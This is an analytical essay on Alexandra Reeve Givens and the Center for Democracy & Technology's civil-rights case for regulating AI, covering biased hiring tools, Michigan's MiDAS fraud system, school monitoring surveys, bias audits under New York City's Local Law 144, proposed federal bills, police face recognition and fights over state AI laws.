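# Alexandra Reeve Givens on civil rights and the regulation of AI

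## Why Givens treats automated decisions as a civil-rights matter

Alexandra Reeve Givens is a lawyer who has led the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital life, since 2020. She was previously chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she handled voting rights, consumer protection and online speech, and founding executive director of Georgetown University's Institute for Technology Law & Policy. In repeated testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence, she has mainly argued that AI is a subject for civil-rights law now because employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies already use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a benefit. In the February 2026 Washingtonian interview *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says*, she said she became convinced in her first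 years of work that "the fight for civil rights in the 21st century is a technology fight."

CDT was founded in 1994. Its staff publish research, advise federal and state lawmakers on bills, and lobby companies to change their products. It runs projects on workers' rights and technology in schools, and has a lab of technologists who work on AI governance. Givens has expanded its work on disability.

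At the time of *How A.I. Could Hurt Your Cause*, a 2023 interview with Givens in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, foundations supplied nearly half of CDT's money and corporations about a third. The corporate donors included Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. This raises the concern that CDT will go easy on the firms that fund it when it presses for rules on AI. Givens replied that the corporate donations are unrestricted, that CDT has too many funders to depend on any one company, and that internal policies leave staff free to take their own positions. As an example, she said CDT led a coalition of more than 90 groups that told Apple, a donor for years, that it had been wrong to change its privacy policies as it did.

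The corporate share has since come down. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Financials* lists income of $10.5 million for 2024, with 24% from corporations and 56% from foundations. (Those figures are unaudited; the tax filing summarized in ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* shows revenue of $11.3 million.) Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. The split between companies and foundations is a little less clear-cut than it looks, since the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder, also gave at least $500,000. The Apple episode is decent evidence that a donation does not buy CDT's silence about a particular decision, but it can't show whether donors' interests affect which subjects CDT takes up and how far its proposals go.

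### Two terms

A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, schooling, public benefits or liberty. The term covers a state agency's software calculating how much home care the state will fund for a disabled person, but not a streaming service's software picking the next film.

Givens's position relies mainly on the legal idea of disparate impact. A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a legally protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a résumé screener might mark down gaps in employment without referring to sex. But if more women than men in the applicant pool have taken time off to raise children, women will miss out on interviews more often, and the employer will need a good job-related reason for penalizing the gaps.

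Givens (2023), in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, told the Senate's homeland security committee that an AI system with a disparate impact on protected classes "may violate long-standing civil rights laws," and that agencies should enforce those laws even when the facts are new. Disparate impact does not require intent to harm, which makes the concept well suited to software, since a program has no motive to prove.

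### The argument of March 2023

Givens used hiring as her example in that testimony. Vendors build many hiring tools by studying a company's "successful" employees and then scoring applicants for the same traits. If the company has mostly hired one kind of person, the tool learns to favor similar applicants. Givens mentioned a screener that scored candidates higher if they were named Jared and had "lacrosse" on their résumé. She drew four lessons about AI in general from hiring.

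Givens began with scale. A prejudiced manager, a "bad apple," affects only the decisions that manager makes, while a flawed tool repeats its mistake for everyone it scores. If the vendor sells the tool widely, the mistake spreads across a whole sector under what she called a veil of data-based "objectivity."

Human bias is systemic too. Managers share prejudices, and a company-wide rule that every clerk must hold a degree is as uniform as any algorithm. But a shared tool makes different employers wrongly reject the same people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employers each wrongly turn down a qualified applicant 30% of the time. If ten reviewers err independently, the chance that this applicant gets ten wrong rejections is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten employers use the same screener, and it gives the same résumé the same score each time, the chance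 is 30%. The error rate per application is the same, but the shared screener shuts some people out of the whole market. Real reviewers don't err independently, so the true gap is smaller, and its size depends on how many employers share a vendor, which Givens doesn't give in her discussion of hiring. Still, this part of the argument is the most specific to automation. Givens could also have said more about one advantage of a shared screener, which is that engineers can test and repair it, while nobody can do that with a thousand managers.

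Givens next argued that a bad tool also harms the business or agency that buys it. Employers like the promised efficiency but have few standards for judging the product, so they may end up with one that picks the wrong people and exposes the employer to lawsuits. In an example from MIT Technology Review, a researcher answered an English-language automated video interview in German, and the tool still rated her a 73% personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the vendor explained that the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice." (Speaking to Washingtonian three years later, Givens described a test of this kind with a score of 80%.) This was one trial of one product, but it casts doubt on whether the tool measures what it claims to measure, even apart from any question of bias.

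Employers were buying dubious personality tests long before machine learning, so little here is special to AI. The point is mostly useful politically, because it gives businesses their own reason to want testing. Givens takes it too far when she says that facing the risks "benefits everyone." An employer with 2,000 applications for one post may be content with a tool that rejects half of the good candidates, as long as the shortlist is decent. The harm falls on the rejected candidates, and the employer never sees it. When the employer and the applicant want different things, the employer's self-interest won't protect the applicant, so the case for legal duties has to rest on the applicant's claim alone.

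Job applicants often don't know that a tool has scored them, let alone how, and regulators and advocates know little more. Human decisions are hardly transparent either, since a rejected candidate rarely learns the real reason and the manager may not know it. In one respect software is easier to examine than a person, because a tester can feed it the same résumé twice with a single line changed. Givens (2026), in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, cited a 2024 study that did almost exactly this and found that ChatGPT consistently ranked résumés with disability-related honors and credentials below the same résumés without them. The obstacle is therefore access to the tool, which vendors and employers control and could grant. Secrecy also harms disabled applicants who need a different format, because they have no reason to ask for one if they don't know that software is timing a game or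 scoring a voice.

Givens's last point was the split between developer and deployer. One company designs the tool, and many others use it for their own jobs and applicants. The developer can't see how the tool performs in every setting, and the deployer can't inspect how it works. Givens concluded that someone must repeatedly audit these systems where they are in use. Her stated reason, that AI tools "learn and adapt from their real-time use," is too general, since many deployed models stay fixed until the vendor releases a new version. Repeated audits are still needed, because applicants and jobs change even when the model doesn't. Responsibility is also divided when employers use recruitment agencies or benefits offices hire contractors, but it is harder to assign with software because each side can plausibly say that the fault lay in the part it couldn't see.

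### Three cases

Amazon's résumé tool is the best-known example of the mechanism that Givens describes. Citing a 2018 Reuters report, she said Amazon scrapped a screener it was developing after finding that it gave less value to résumés that referred to women's colleges or women's sports teams. This is good evidence that a model can pick up a preference nobody wrote down, but weaker evidence of harm. Amazon was both developer and would-be deployer, it found the fault itself, and Givens cited no applicant who lost a job through the tool. If anything, Amazon tested a product and acted on the result, which is what she wants companies to do. It is more troubling that other employers might buy a similar tool and never check it, but we can't estimate how many do from a case that came to light because someone checked.

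In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, settled with iTutorGroup for $365,000. According to Givens, the company's screening tool was automatically rejecting applicants over 55 or 60. A fixed age cut-off looks like a rule that somebody typed in, and a clerk given the same instruction would have rejected the same people. The case isn't an example of disparate impact either, because a rule that rejects people for their age is not neutral on its face. It does support Givens's claim that old law can handle new tools, but only to a limited extent, because a settlement leaves no court ruling and $365,000 would not worry a large employer.

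MiDAS, the system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to detect fraud from 2013 to 2015, is by far the most serious of the three. It wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some of those people went bankrupt. Michigan announced a $20 million settlement in 2022, after seven years of litigation. Split equally among everyone wrongly flagged, that would be $500 to $1,000 each, before any lawyers' fees.

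Most of Givens's argument fits this case well. One system replaced the judgment of many caseworkers, so it made tens of thousands of errors, and the agency that relied on it spent years in court. But the cause Givens named was "errors in database linkage, among other factors," and faulty database links are a problem of ordinary data processing. Her idea of AI harm therefore includes simple automation, and she is open about this, writing of "AI or automated systems" throughout her testimony.

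For the person whose wages the state has seized, it hardly matters whether the error came from machine learning or other software, and a law that covered only machine learning would be easy for agencies to avoid. But the distinction does affect the choice of remedy. A test for bias in a learned model would probably have missed a bad database link, whereas a quick appeal to a human before any garnishment, one of the safeguards Givens listed, could have stopped much of the damage whatever the cause. The distinction also limits what the case can prove, since errors in a 2013 fraud system are poor evidence about how a current language model would treat the same claims.

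It is also hard to say what makes MiDAS a civil-rights matter. Givens says that low-income applicants suffered badly, but she gives no breakdown by race, sex or disability, so the case as she tells it is not one of disparate impact. The wrong was procedural, because the state took people's money over an accusation it had not properly checked. Her other examples from public benefits are similar. A CDT report that she cited covers court rulings from Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia on software that states had adopted to run home-care programs under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. Design errors, a lack of explanation and the absence of proper human review violated due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away.

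In Givens's work, "civil rights" covers complaints about both unequal treatment of groups and unfair treatment of individuals by an institution with power over them. Her hiring examples mostly concern unequal treatment, and her benefits examples unfair procedure. A tool could have one problem without the other. For example, a fraud detector that falsely accused every group at the same rate would pass a test for disparate impact but still seriously harm the people it falsely accused.

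### The school surveys

In January 2026 Givens made the argument to the House committee on education and the workforce, with CDT's polling as her main evidence on schools. For *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,018 parents of children in those grades. They ran the surveys online between June and August 2025, using quotas, and weighting where needed, to make each sample resemble its national population. They found that 85% of the teachers and 86% of the students had used AI during the 2024-25 school year.

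The survey figures most closely related to consequential decisions concern monitoring software, which tracks what students search for, write and look at online. Schools mostly present it as a safety measure. Of the teachers surveyed, 89% said their school uses it, but only half of the parents knew that their child's school did. The researchers asked the 716 teachers at monitored schools about the consequences. According to the figures Givens gave the committee, 51% knew of a student who got in trouble as a result, 25% knew of one whom law enforcement had contacted, and 6% knew of one whom immigration enforcement had contacted. Laird and colleagues add that such consequences have "largely stabilized or slightly decreased" since the previous year, which Givens does not mention in her passage on monitoring.

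The 25% is a share of teachers, and it is weak evidence about the share of students or even of schools. The question was about "a student" at the teacher's school, so fifty teachers could answer yes because they all heard about the same police visit, and none would if the principal kept it quiet. "Law enforcement" includes school resource officers, the police stationed in schools, so the contact may have been anything from a chat in a corridor to an arrest. The answers also don't show whether the alert was right, and some of these students may have been in real danger. Schools without the software call the police too, but only 9% of teachers, roughly 70 people, said that their school does no monitoring, which leaves very few for comparison. Sampling error is the least of the problems. It would be about three percentage points either way in a random sample, but this was an online quota sample.

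A civil-rights argument depends on evidence that monitoring harms some groups more than others, and that evidence comes from older rounds of the polling. In 2022, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that they or someone they knew had been outed because of the software, meaning that others learned their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. LGBTQ+ students were also more likely than their peers to report getting in trouble or being contacted by law enforcement. CDT's most detailed work on protected groups covers the 2021-22 school year, which is a long time ago for this kind of software.

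The other set of findings links harm to heavy use of AI in schools. Among students who reported the most kinds of AI use in their classes (four to six), 61% had heard of a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording, of someone connected with their school, compared with 16% of those who reported one or none. In the first group, 32% said they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with an AI system, compared with 9% in the second. Givens told the committee that troubling uses of chatbots "increased among students whose school frequently uses AI." That wording suggests a change over time, but the survey compares different students at a single moment. Elizabeth Laird, the lead researcher, was more careful in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), where she spoke of correlations.

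Several things other than classroom AI could produce those gaps. A student keen on the technology will notice more of it in lessons and have more friends who talk to chatbots. People in a large school will hear about more AI use and more incidents. Some respondents say yes more often than others. This or something similar may explain why the teachers who reported the most uses of AI were more likely to report data breaches and unfair treatment of students, and also more likely to agree that AI improves their teaching. Incidents could even lead to AI use, if a deepfake scandal prompts a school to bring AI into its lessons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same schools before and after they adopt a tool, compare them with similar schools that hold off, and count incidents from school records instead of asking who has heard of one.

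## What Givens wants audits to test, and whether they work

Surveys of what harm teachers and students have noticed can't show whether a particular product works. Givens's main remedy is to examine the products themselves through audits, which test an AI system against stated criteria, and impact assessments, which document what a system does, whom it may harm and what anyone has done about it. In January 2026 she told the House committee that independent auditors should assess whether an employment tool is valid, what dangers it poses to workers' rights, privacy and safety, and whether other tools or accommodations are available and would be useful.

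Givens wants audits of hiring tools to test whether a tool measures people's ability to do the job, whether it disadvantages a protected group, and whether the employer could have used something less harmful. A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. New York City's audit law, the main test of the idea so far, requires testing only for bias.

### Validity and the German interview

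The German-language interview that Givens repeatedly cites shows a failure of validity. For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (MIT Technology Review, July 2021), Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann advertised a fake office job on two AI interview services, MyInterview and Curious Thing. Schellmann applied and answered the questions by reading a Wikipedia entry on psychometrics aloud in German. MyInterview's software transcribed this as nonsense English and gave her a 73% match, which put her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. Curious Thing twice gave her 6 out of 9 for English competency, compared with 8.5 when she had answered in English.

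A bias test could easily miss this. Software that ranked applicants at random would select men and women, and people of every racial group, at about the same rate, so it would look fair while being useless. MyInterview's tool wasn't random. It apparently drew on her voice, and voices differ by sex, age and nationality, so a bias test might have detected some bias. But it wouldn't have shown that the tool was ignoring what she said.

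Some validity tests require very few resources. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that identical applications submitted to two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 got inconsistent scores on both. On Talenteria the gap was large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both platforms also favored AI-written CVs over human-written ones.

Deciding what a score should be checked against is harder. ORCAA (2021), an algorithmic auditing consultancy, found that the competency scores from the vendor HireVue's pre-built assessments accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. That is useful if the reviewers and tests are themselves good at picking workers, which the comparison doesn't establish. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found that a chatbot measured extraversion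 and conscientiousness fairly well by the usual psychometric standards, and that its scores were less distorted by people's wish to look good, but that the scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

Outcomes can also favor the software. Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) describes research led by Chicago Booth, with PSG Global Solutions, in which applicants interviewed by an AI were more likely to start the job and to still be there 30 days later than those interviewed by human recruiters. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. Staying for a month is weak evidence that someone does the job well, and conducting an interview is a different task from inferring personality. Still, checking what happens after the interview is the right kind of test, and the result counts against treating all AI interviews as bogus.

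### The four-fifths rule

Most bias audits in hiring compare selection rates. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 60 of the men (30%) and 33 of the women (22%). Auditors divide the lower rate by the higher to get the impact ratio, here 0.73. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced three more women, the women's rate would be 24%, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, and the tool would pass. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC itself calls the four-fifths threshold "merely a rule of thumb."

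A ratio of 0.73 isn't enough to show whether the employer has done anything wrong. The tool might be a timed typing game that predicts performance in a data-entry job. But if an untimed sample of the actual work predicts performance just as well, with a ratio of 0.95, it's hard to see why the employer should keep the game. An auditor who checked only the game's validity and ratio would miss this alternative.

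The ratio itself does not work for disability, as Givens argued in a February 2020 Slate article, *How Algorithmic Bias Hurts People With Disabilities*. Some vendors were by then testing their tools for bias against women and people of color, but Givens later summarized her argument as being that those tests do not work for disability discrimination. One reason is that disabilities vary, and another is that data is missing because "often people don't want to disclose their disabilities," as she told Carrizal (2020) in *How AI Technology Discriminates Against Job Candidates With Disabilities*. Givens and Morris (2020) made the same two points to researchers in *Centering disability perspectives in algorithmic fairness, accountability, & transparency*.

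Suppose 100 disabled people apply through a computer game that other applicants pass 30% of the time. For 90 of them, the disability makes no difference, and 27 pass. The other ten can't operate the game, so they all fail. The pass rate for disabled applicants is 27%, or 0.9 times the rate for other applicants, so the tool comfortably passes the audit even though it shuts out ten people.

Splitting the group by type of disability doesn't help much. If three of the ten are blind, an auditor will see that all three failed, but on a fair test with a 70% failure rate, three people would all fail about a third of the time (0.7 cubed is 34%). The auditor also has to know who is blind. NBC New York cites a survey by Inclusively, a company that sells workplace personalization software, in which 56% of disabled workers did not disclose their need for accommodations.

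The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) recommends qualitative analysis instead of reliance on statistics. An auditor who notices that a game requires a mouse can work out who will fail it without a sample. The report gives the example of a test that asks applicants to match faces to emotions, which autistic people generally do less well on. If the job doesn't require that skill, the test is illegal under the Americans with Disabilities Act. If it does, the employer still has to consider whether the individual applicant could do the job with reasonable accommodations, which the employer can't determine from a group average.

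I think the argument against ratios is convincing, but the replacement depends heavily on the auditor's judgment, which makes it harder for a regulator to enforce. Givens has not always kept the distinction clear. *In our tech reckoning, people with disabilities are demanding a reckoning*, a later op-ed she co-wrote, asks that bias audits assess effects on disabled people "just as they do based on gender and race," although by her own argument audits would have to assess those effects differently.

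### How the demand has developed

In March 2023 Givens supported bills that would have made developers disclose how high-risk tools are designed, test them, and share the analysis with an outside regulator. She called this "not a solve-all." That October, she told a Senate forum on AI that assessments must continue for as long as a system is in use, in the setting where it is used (*Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, 2023). She also warned against a law that would let companies "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards." By January 2026 she was asking for independent auditors before and after deployment.

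The request included repeated testing from the start, but who does the testing has changed. The 2023 version allowed a developer to test its own product as long as a regulator saw the results. CDT had already gone further in its 2020 report, which recommended an independent third-party auditor and public disclosure of methods and results. CDT also told employers to keep the training data, assessment criteria and hiring decisions that an auditor would need.

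Givens cites the *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* for the January 2026 list. CDT and a coalition of civil-rights groups published the standards in December 2022. She also cites them for letting applicants raise concerns about a tool and for consulting workers on its design and evaluation. CDT's AI Governance Lab advises AI companies on good practice and helps the organizations that buy their products use them well. Describing CDT's work to Washingtonian in February 2026, Givens said testing should ensure that tools are "fit for purpose and not causing discrimination or harm." Her description covers validity and bias but not the search for alternatives.

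In 2025, CDT researchers drew up an eight-part rubric for assessing what companies tell the public about their school products, including what a product is for, how the company protects student privacy and where the product shouldn't be used. They applied it to more than 100 school products that incorporate AI. According to Givens, they found little public information, particularly on how companies had tested whether the products work and whether they had adapted them for schools. The review covered only disclosure, so it didn't measure how good the products are. A company may have tested thoroughly and published nothing, but a school that relies on public information can't distinguish it from a company that never tested.

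### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried something close to the bias part of Givens's proposal. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require audits to cover disability or age.

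For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for these documents from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. Most of the employers were firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a job seeker might, but did not submit applications. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents that had been missed. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

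The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. An employer with no posted audit might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have done the audit and hidden it. Some of these are breaches and some aren't, but an outsider can't tell which applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

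Givens told Congress in January 2026 that the law is "ineffectual" because AI companies have substantial discretion over whether they need to comply. She is right about the discretion, but it belongs mainly to the employers, as her footnote makes clear. In the same footnote, she treats the low figures as noncompliance, an inference Wright and colleagues warn against.

Published audits may make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from them were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that withholds an audit risks fines of up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, but posting a bad ratio could give evidence to federal regulators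 or private litigants and cost the employer much more.

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, later analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found that many tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule when they allowed for applicants whose race or sex was missing from the data. In the earlier example, a tool that advances 36 women just passes. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6.

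The team also argues that the law's measures don't match how employers use the tools. When a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants may interview only the top 20. Fifty men and 50 women could score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1, even if the top 20 included 15 men and only five women, for a ratio of 0.33.

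In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called that enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 problems were only potential, but this is better evidence of breaches than the 5% figure because two sets of officials looked at the same companies. It also suggests that a tighter definition would not have been enough without an agency willing to check. The title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,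 NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that the city has promised to improve.

### Objections to audits

Audits can give false assurance. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that it made companies prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, although an employer could publish a very poor impact ratio and still comply. Vendors can also advertise a favorable audit that tested only a narrow question. Givens in effect asks for tougher audits, with independent auditors and standards that address the actual risks. That would address the narrow scope, but only partly the auditors' incentives. Her January 2026 list leaves open who would choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who depends on the client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient.

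Another objection is that audits cost small firms most relative to their size, because much of the work is the same whether an employer hires five people or 5,000. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. That is a loss only if the tools were any good. In October 2023 Givens gave the small-business owner as one example of a buyer who can't tell whether a hiring tool discriminates. This is a good argument for making the vendor test its product once for all its customers, but a weaker one for testing in each workplace, which Givens also wants. A firm with 40 applicants a year would pay for an audit based on too little data to be meaningful. New York's rules partly solve this by letting employers who share a vendor pool their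 data, but the pooled results don't show what happens at any one employer.

Finally, auditors lack agreed measures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that New York's rules leave it largely to the auditor how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by employees of a firm that sells audit software, lists problems with the law's metrics, data and coverage of demographic groups. Givens largely agrees. In October 2023 she told senators that innovation was nowhere "more urgently needed" than in methods for evaluating AI systems and reducing their risks, and asked Congress to fund the research. Without agreed measures, it is too early to write a single pass mark into law. But lawmakers need not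 wait to require tests, since reading Wikipedia aloud in German and submitting the same application twice both exposed serious faults without an agreed standard.

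## The laws Givens asks for, and the dispute over state rules

In her statements to Congress, Givens has asked for four kinds of rule, which would apply together. Agencies would enforce existing civil-rights and consumer-protection laws. Congress would add general rules requiring companies that build or use AI to test their systems, disclose how they work, avoid discrimination and protect personal data. Committees would write narrower rules for particular uses, such as lending or deepfake fraud. The government would follow binding standards for its own AI, including systems it buys from private companies.

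Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but a new ban may still be useful because the general duties are partly meant to help people use rights they already have. Givens told senators in October 2023 that testing and transparency should help people find out how a system may discriminate against them and how to "vindicate their rights."

But one of the employment rules she supports goes well beyond current law. In January 2026 Givens listed, among measures that policymakers are "rightly considering," a rule that employers may use AI in employment decisions only when it clearly measures whether someone can do, or is doing, the essential functions of the job. Under disparate-impact law, an employer has to justify a selection tool only if the tool disadvantages a protected group. Software that scored everyone's voice in an equally arbitrary way would therefore generally be legal now, but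 the stricter rule would prohibit it whatever its effect on different groups. Employers would also have to explain adverse decisions, as lenders already must when they refuse credit.

Givens's privacy proposals are harder to reconcile with her other proposals. She asks for data minimization, which means that companies collect only the data they need, and for extra protection for sensitive information. That helps applicants, because a screener can't penalize them for a fact that the employer never collected. But an auditor can't compare outcomes by race or disability without data on both. A privacy law would therefore need an exception for bias testing, with limits on what else companies could do with the data.

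### The bills

Givens and CDT have pointed to several federal bills as models. Congress has not enacted any of the first four below, and a bill lapses when the Congress in which it was introduced ends.

| Bill | What it would do | Givens's or CDT's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Require impact assessments of automated decision systems | Givens cited it in June 2023 as a foundation for later law | The version she cited lapsed in January 2023; sponsors have reintroduced it without success |
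| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Set national privacy rules and require algorithmic impact assessments | Givens cited it alongside the bill above | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| Facial Recognition Act (H.R. 9061) | Limit police use of face recognition | CDT endorsed it | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act (S. 262) | Restrict the data employers may use to manage workers | Givens called its approach effective in January 2026 | The version she cited lapsed in January 2025 |
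| No Robot Bosses Act (H.R. 6371) | Require disclosure, validation and civil-rights testing of employers' automated systems | Givens cited it in January 2026 as a more effective approach than New York City's | Introduced in the current Congress; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

The two workplace bills show why Givens wants rules for particular uses as well as general ones. She told the House committee that software that sets the pace of work can injure people and can discriminate against older, disabled or pregnant workers who can do the job but need more breaks. A bias audit of a hiring tool would not detect these harms, because they occur after hiring.

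### Police face recognition and generated images

In June 2023 Givens testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about two uses of AI that she called "vastly different from one another." She wanted strict limits on one and mostly voluntary measures for the other.

Police face recognition, she argued, is dangerous when it works poorly and dangerous in a different way when it works well. In one case, a man spent six days in a Georgia jail because software had misidentified him. In Baltimore, police scanned crowds protesting the death of Freddie Gray, picked out people with outstanding warrants for unrelated offenses, and arrested them on the spot. Better software would have kept the first man out of jail, but it would have made the Baltimore operation more effective. Accuracy standards alone are therefore not enough, and Givens listed six conditions:

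- Police get a warrant, based on probable cause that the person they want to scan committed a crime, with exceptions such as identifying victims.
- They use the technology only to investigate serious offenses.
- They tell people they arrest that they used it.
- They never make an arrest or take other action on the strength of a match alone.
- They don't run untargeted scans of everyone who passes a camera.
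- The software passes independent tests in realistic conditions and meets accuracy standards, with no variation between demographic groups.

The ban on arrests based on a match alone addresses an error that the warrant requirement doesn't prevent. A judge may have good reason to believe that the person in a photo robbed a shop, and the software may still attach the wrong name to the photo. But the word "alone" weakens the ban. If an officer puts the matched person in a photo lineup and the witness picks them out, the arrest no longer rests on the match alone. Yet the software chose that face because it resembles the robber's, so the witness's agreement adds much less than it seems to. The accuracy standard, by contrast, is too strict if read literally, because almost any software would fail a test of "no variance" between groups.

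To support the ban on untargeted scans, Givens cited pilot programs that had produced "false positives of 81 to 96 percent." Those figures, which come from British trials reported in 2019, are best understood as shares of the alerts, not of the people scanned. Suppose that cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and that the software flags all ten along with 1% of everyone else. It will produce about 110 alerts, of which 91% are wrong. Newer software may do better, but Givens would keep the ban even then, because she considers such scanning dragnet surveillance. In its newsletter *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology criticized an untargeted system already in use in New Orleans.

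CDT also supports a stricter measure than the six conditions. Givens wrote in a footnote that it supports a moratorium on police use while lawmakers work out the restrictions.

Givens opposed compulsory provenance marks for generated images. These marks are signals attached to a file that show who made it, when, and how it was edited. She praised the Content Authenticity Initiative, a voluntary scheme, but argued that legally requiring the marks, or banning people from sharing images without them, would suppress lawful pictures by people who lack the resources to comply, who would be in danger if someone traced the image to them, or who don't want to take part. Heavy restrictions on altered images, she said, would also affect parody and film-making, and would "quickly run afoul of the First Amendment."

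Instead she wanted prosecutors to use existing laws on fraud, extortion and harassment. She wanted Congress to fund detection research and help public institutions debunk fakes. She again called for developers to test high-risk systems and disclose the results.

This argument is convincing against putting the duty on everyone who posts a picture, but weaker against a narrower rule requiring image generators to mark their output as AI-made. The mark needn't identify the user, and the company would pay for it rather than the user. The rule would still compel some disclosure, and people could still remove the mark, but most of the dangers Givens described for a dissident photographer would disappear.

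### Weaker federal enforcement

In 2023, enforcing existing law looked like the easiest of Givens's requests because it requires no new vote in Congress. In 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department had explained how employers could use hiring software without breaking the Americans with Disabilities Act. In April 2023, four federal agencies announced that they would use existing law against discrimination by automated systems. The EEOC also published a document that year on Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, and the Labor Department added its own advice in 2024.

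According to Givens, these documents "became unavailable on the agencies' websites in 2025." But the Department of Education published guidance on AI in schools that July, including principles on privacy and civil liberties. Guidance only explains the law, so employers have the same duties under the statutes as before, but less help complying with them.

The change in enforcement policy matters more. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But many applicants don't know that software scored them, and hardly any could collect the figures needed to show a pattern, whereas a federal agency can demand those figures from an employer. Private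 lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for federal enforcement in the cases that Givens worries about most.

*America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, a critical essay (MacCleery, 2026), argued that the Biden administration had relied on executive action instead of legislation, and that its policy was "written in sand." Givens asked for legislation throughout, but her side got mostly agency guidance.

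### The attempts to stop state laws

With less federal enforcement and no new federal statute, states became the main source of new rules. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would block many of those rules.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A Senate version would have required states to accept the ban to get federal broadband money. The Center for Democracy & Technology said there was "no acceptable version" of the ban. With more than 50 other groups, it warned that the ban could even prevent states from enforcing their civil-rights laws. A five-year compromise failed, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

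That vote probably overstates the opposition to preemption in general, because congressional leaders tried again within months. They sought to add it to the annual defense bill in November and failed, according to *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

Trump then turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11, 2025. A president can't override state laws, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) points out, so the order relies on pressuring the states. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also criticized Colorado's AI Act by name.

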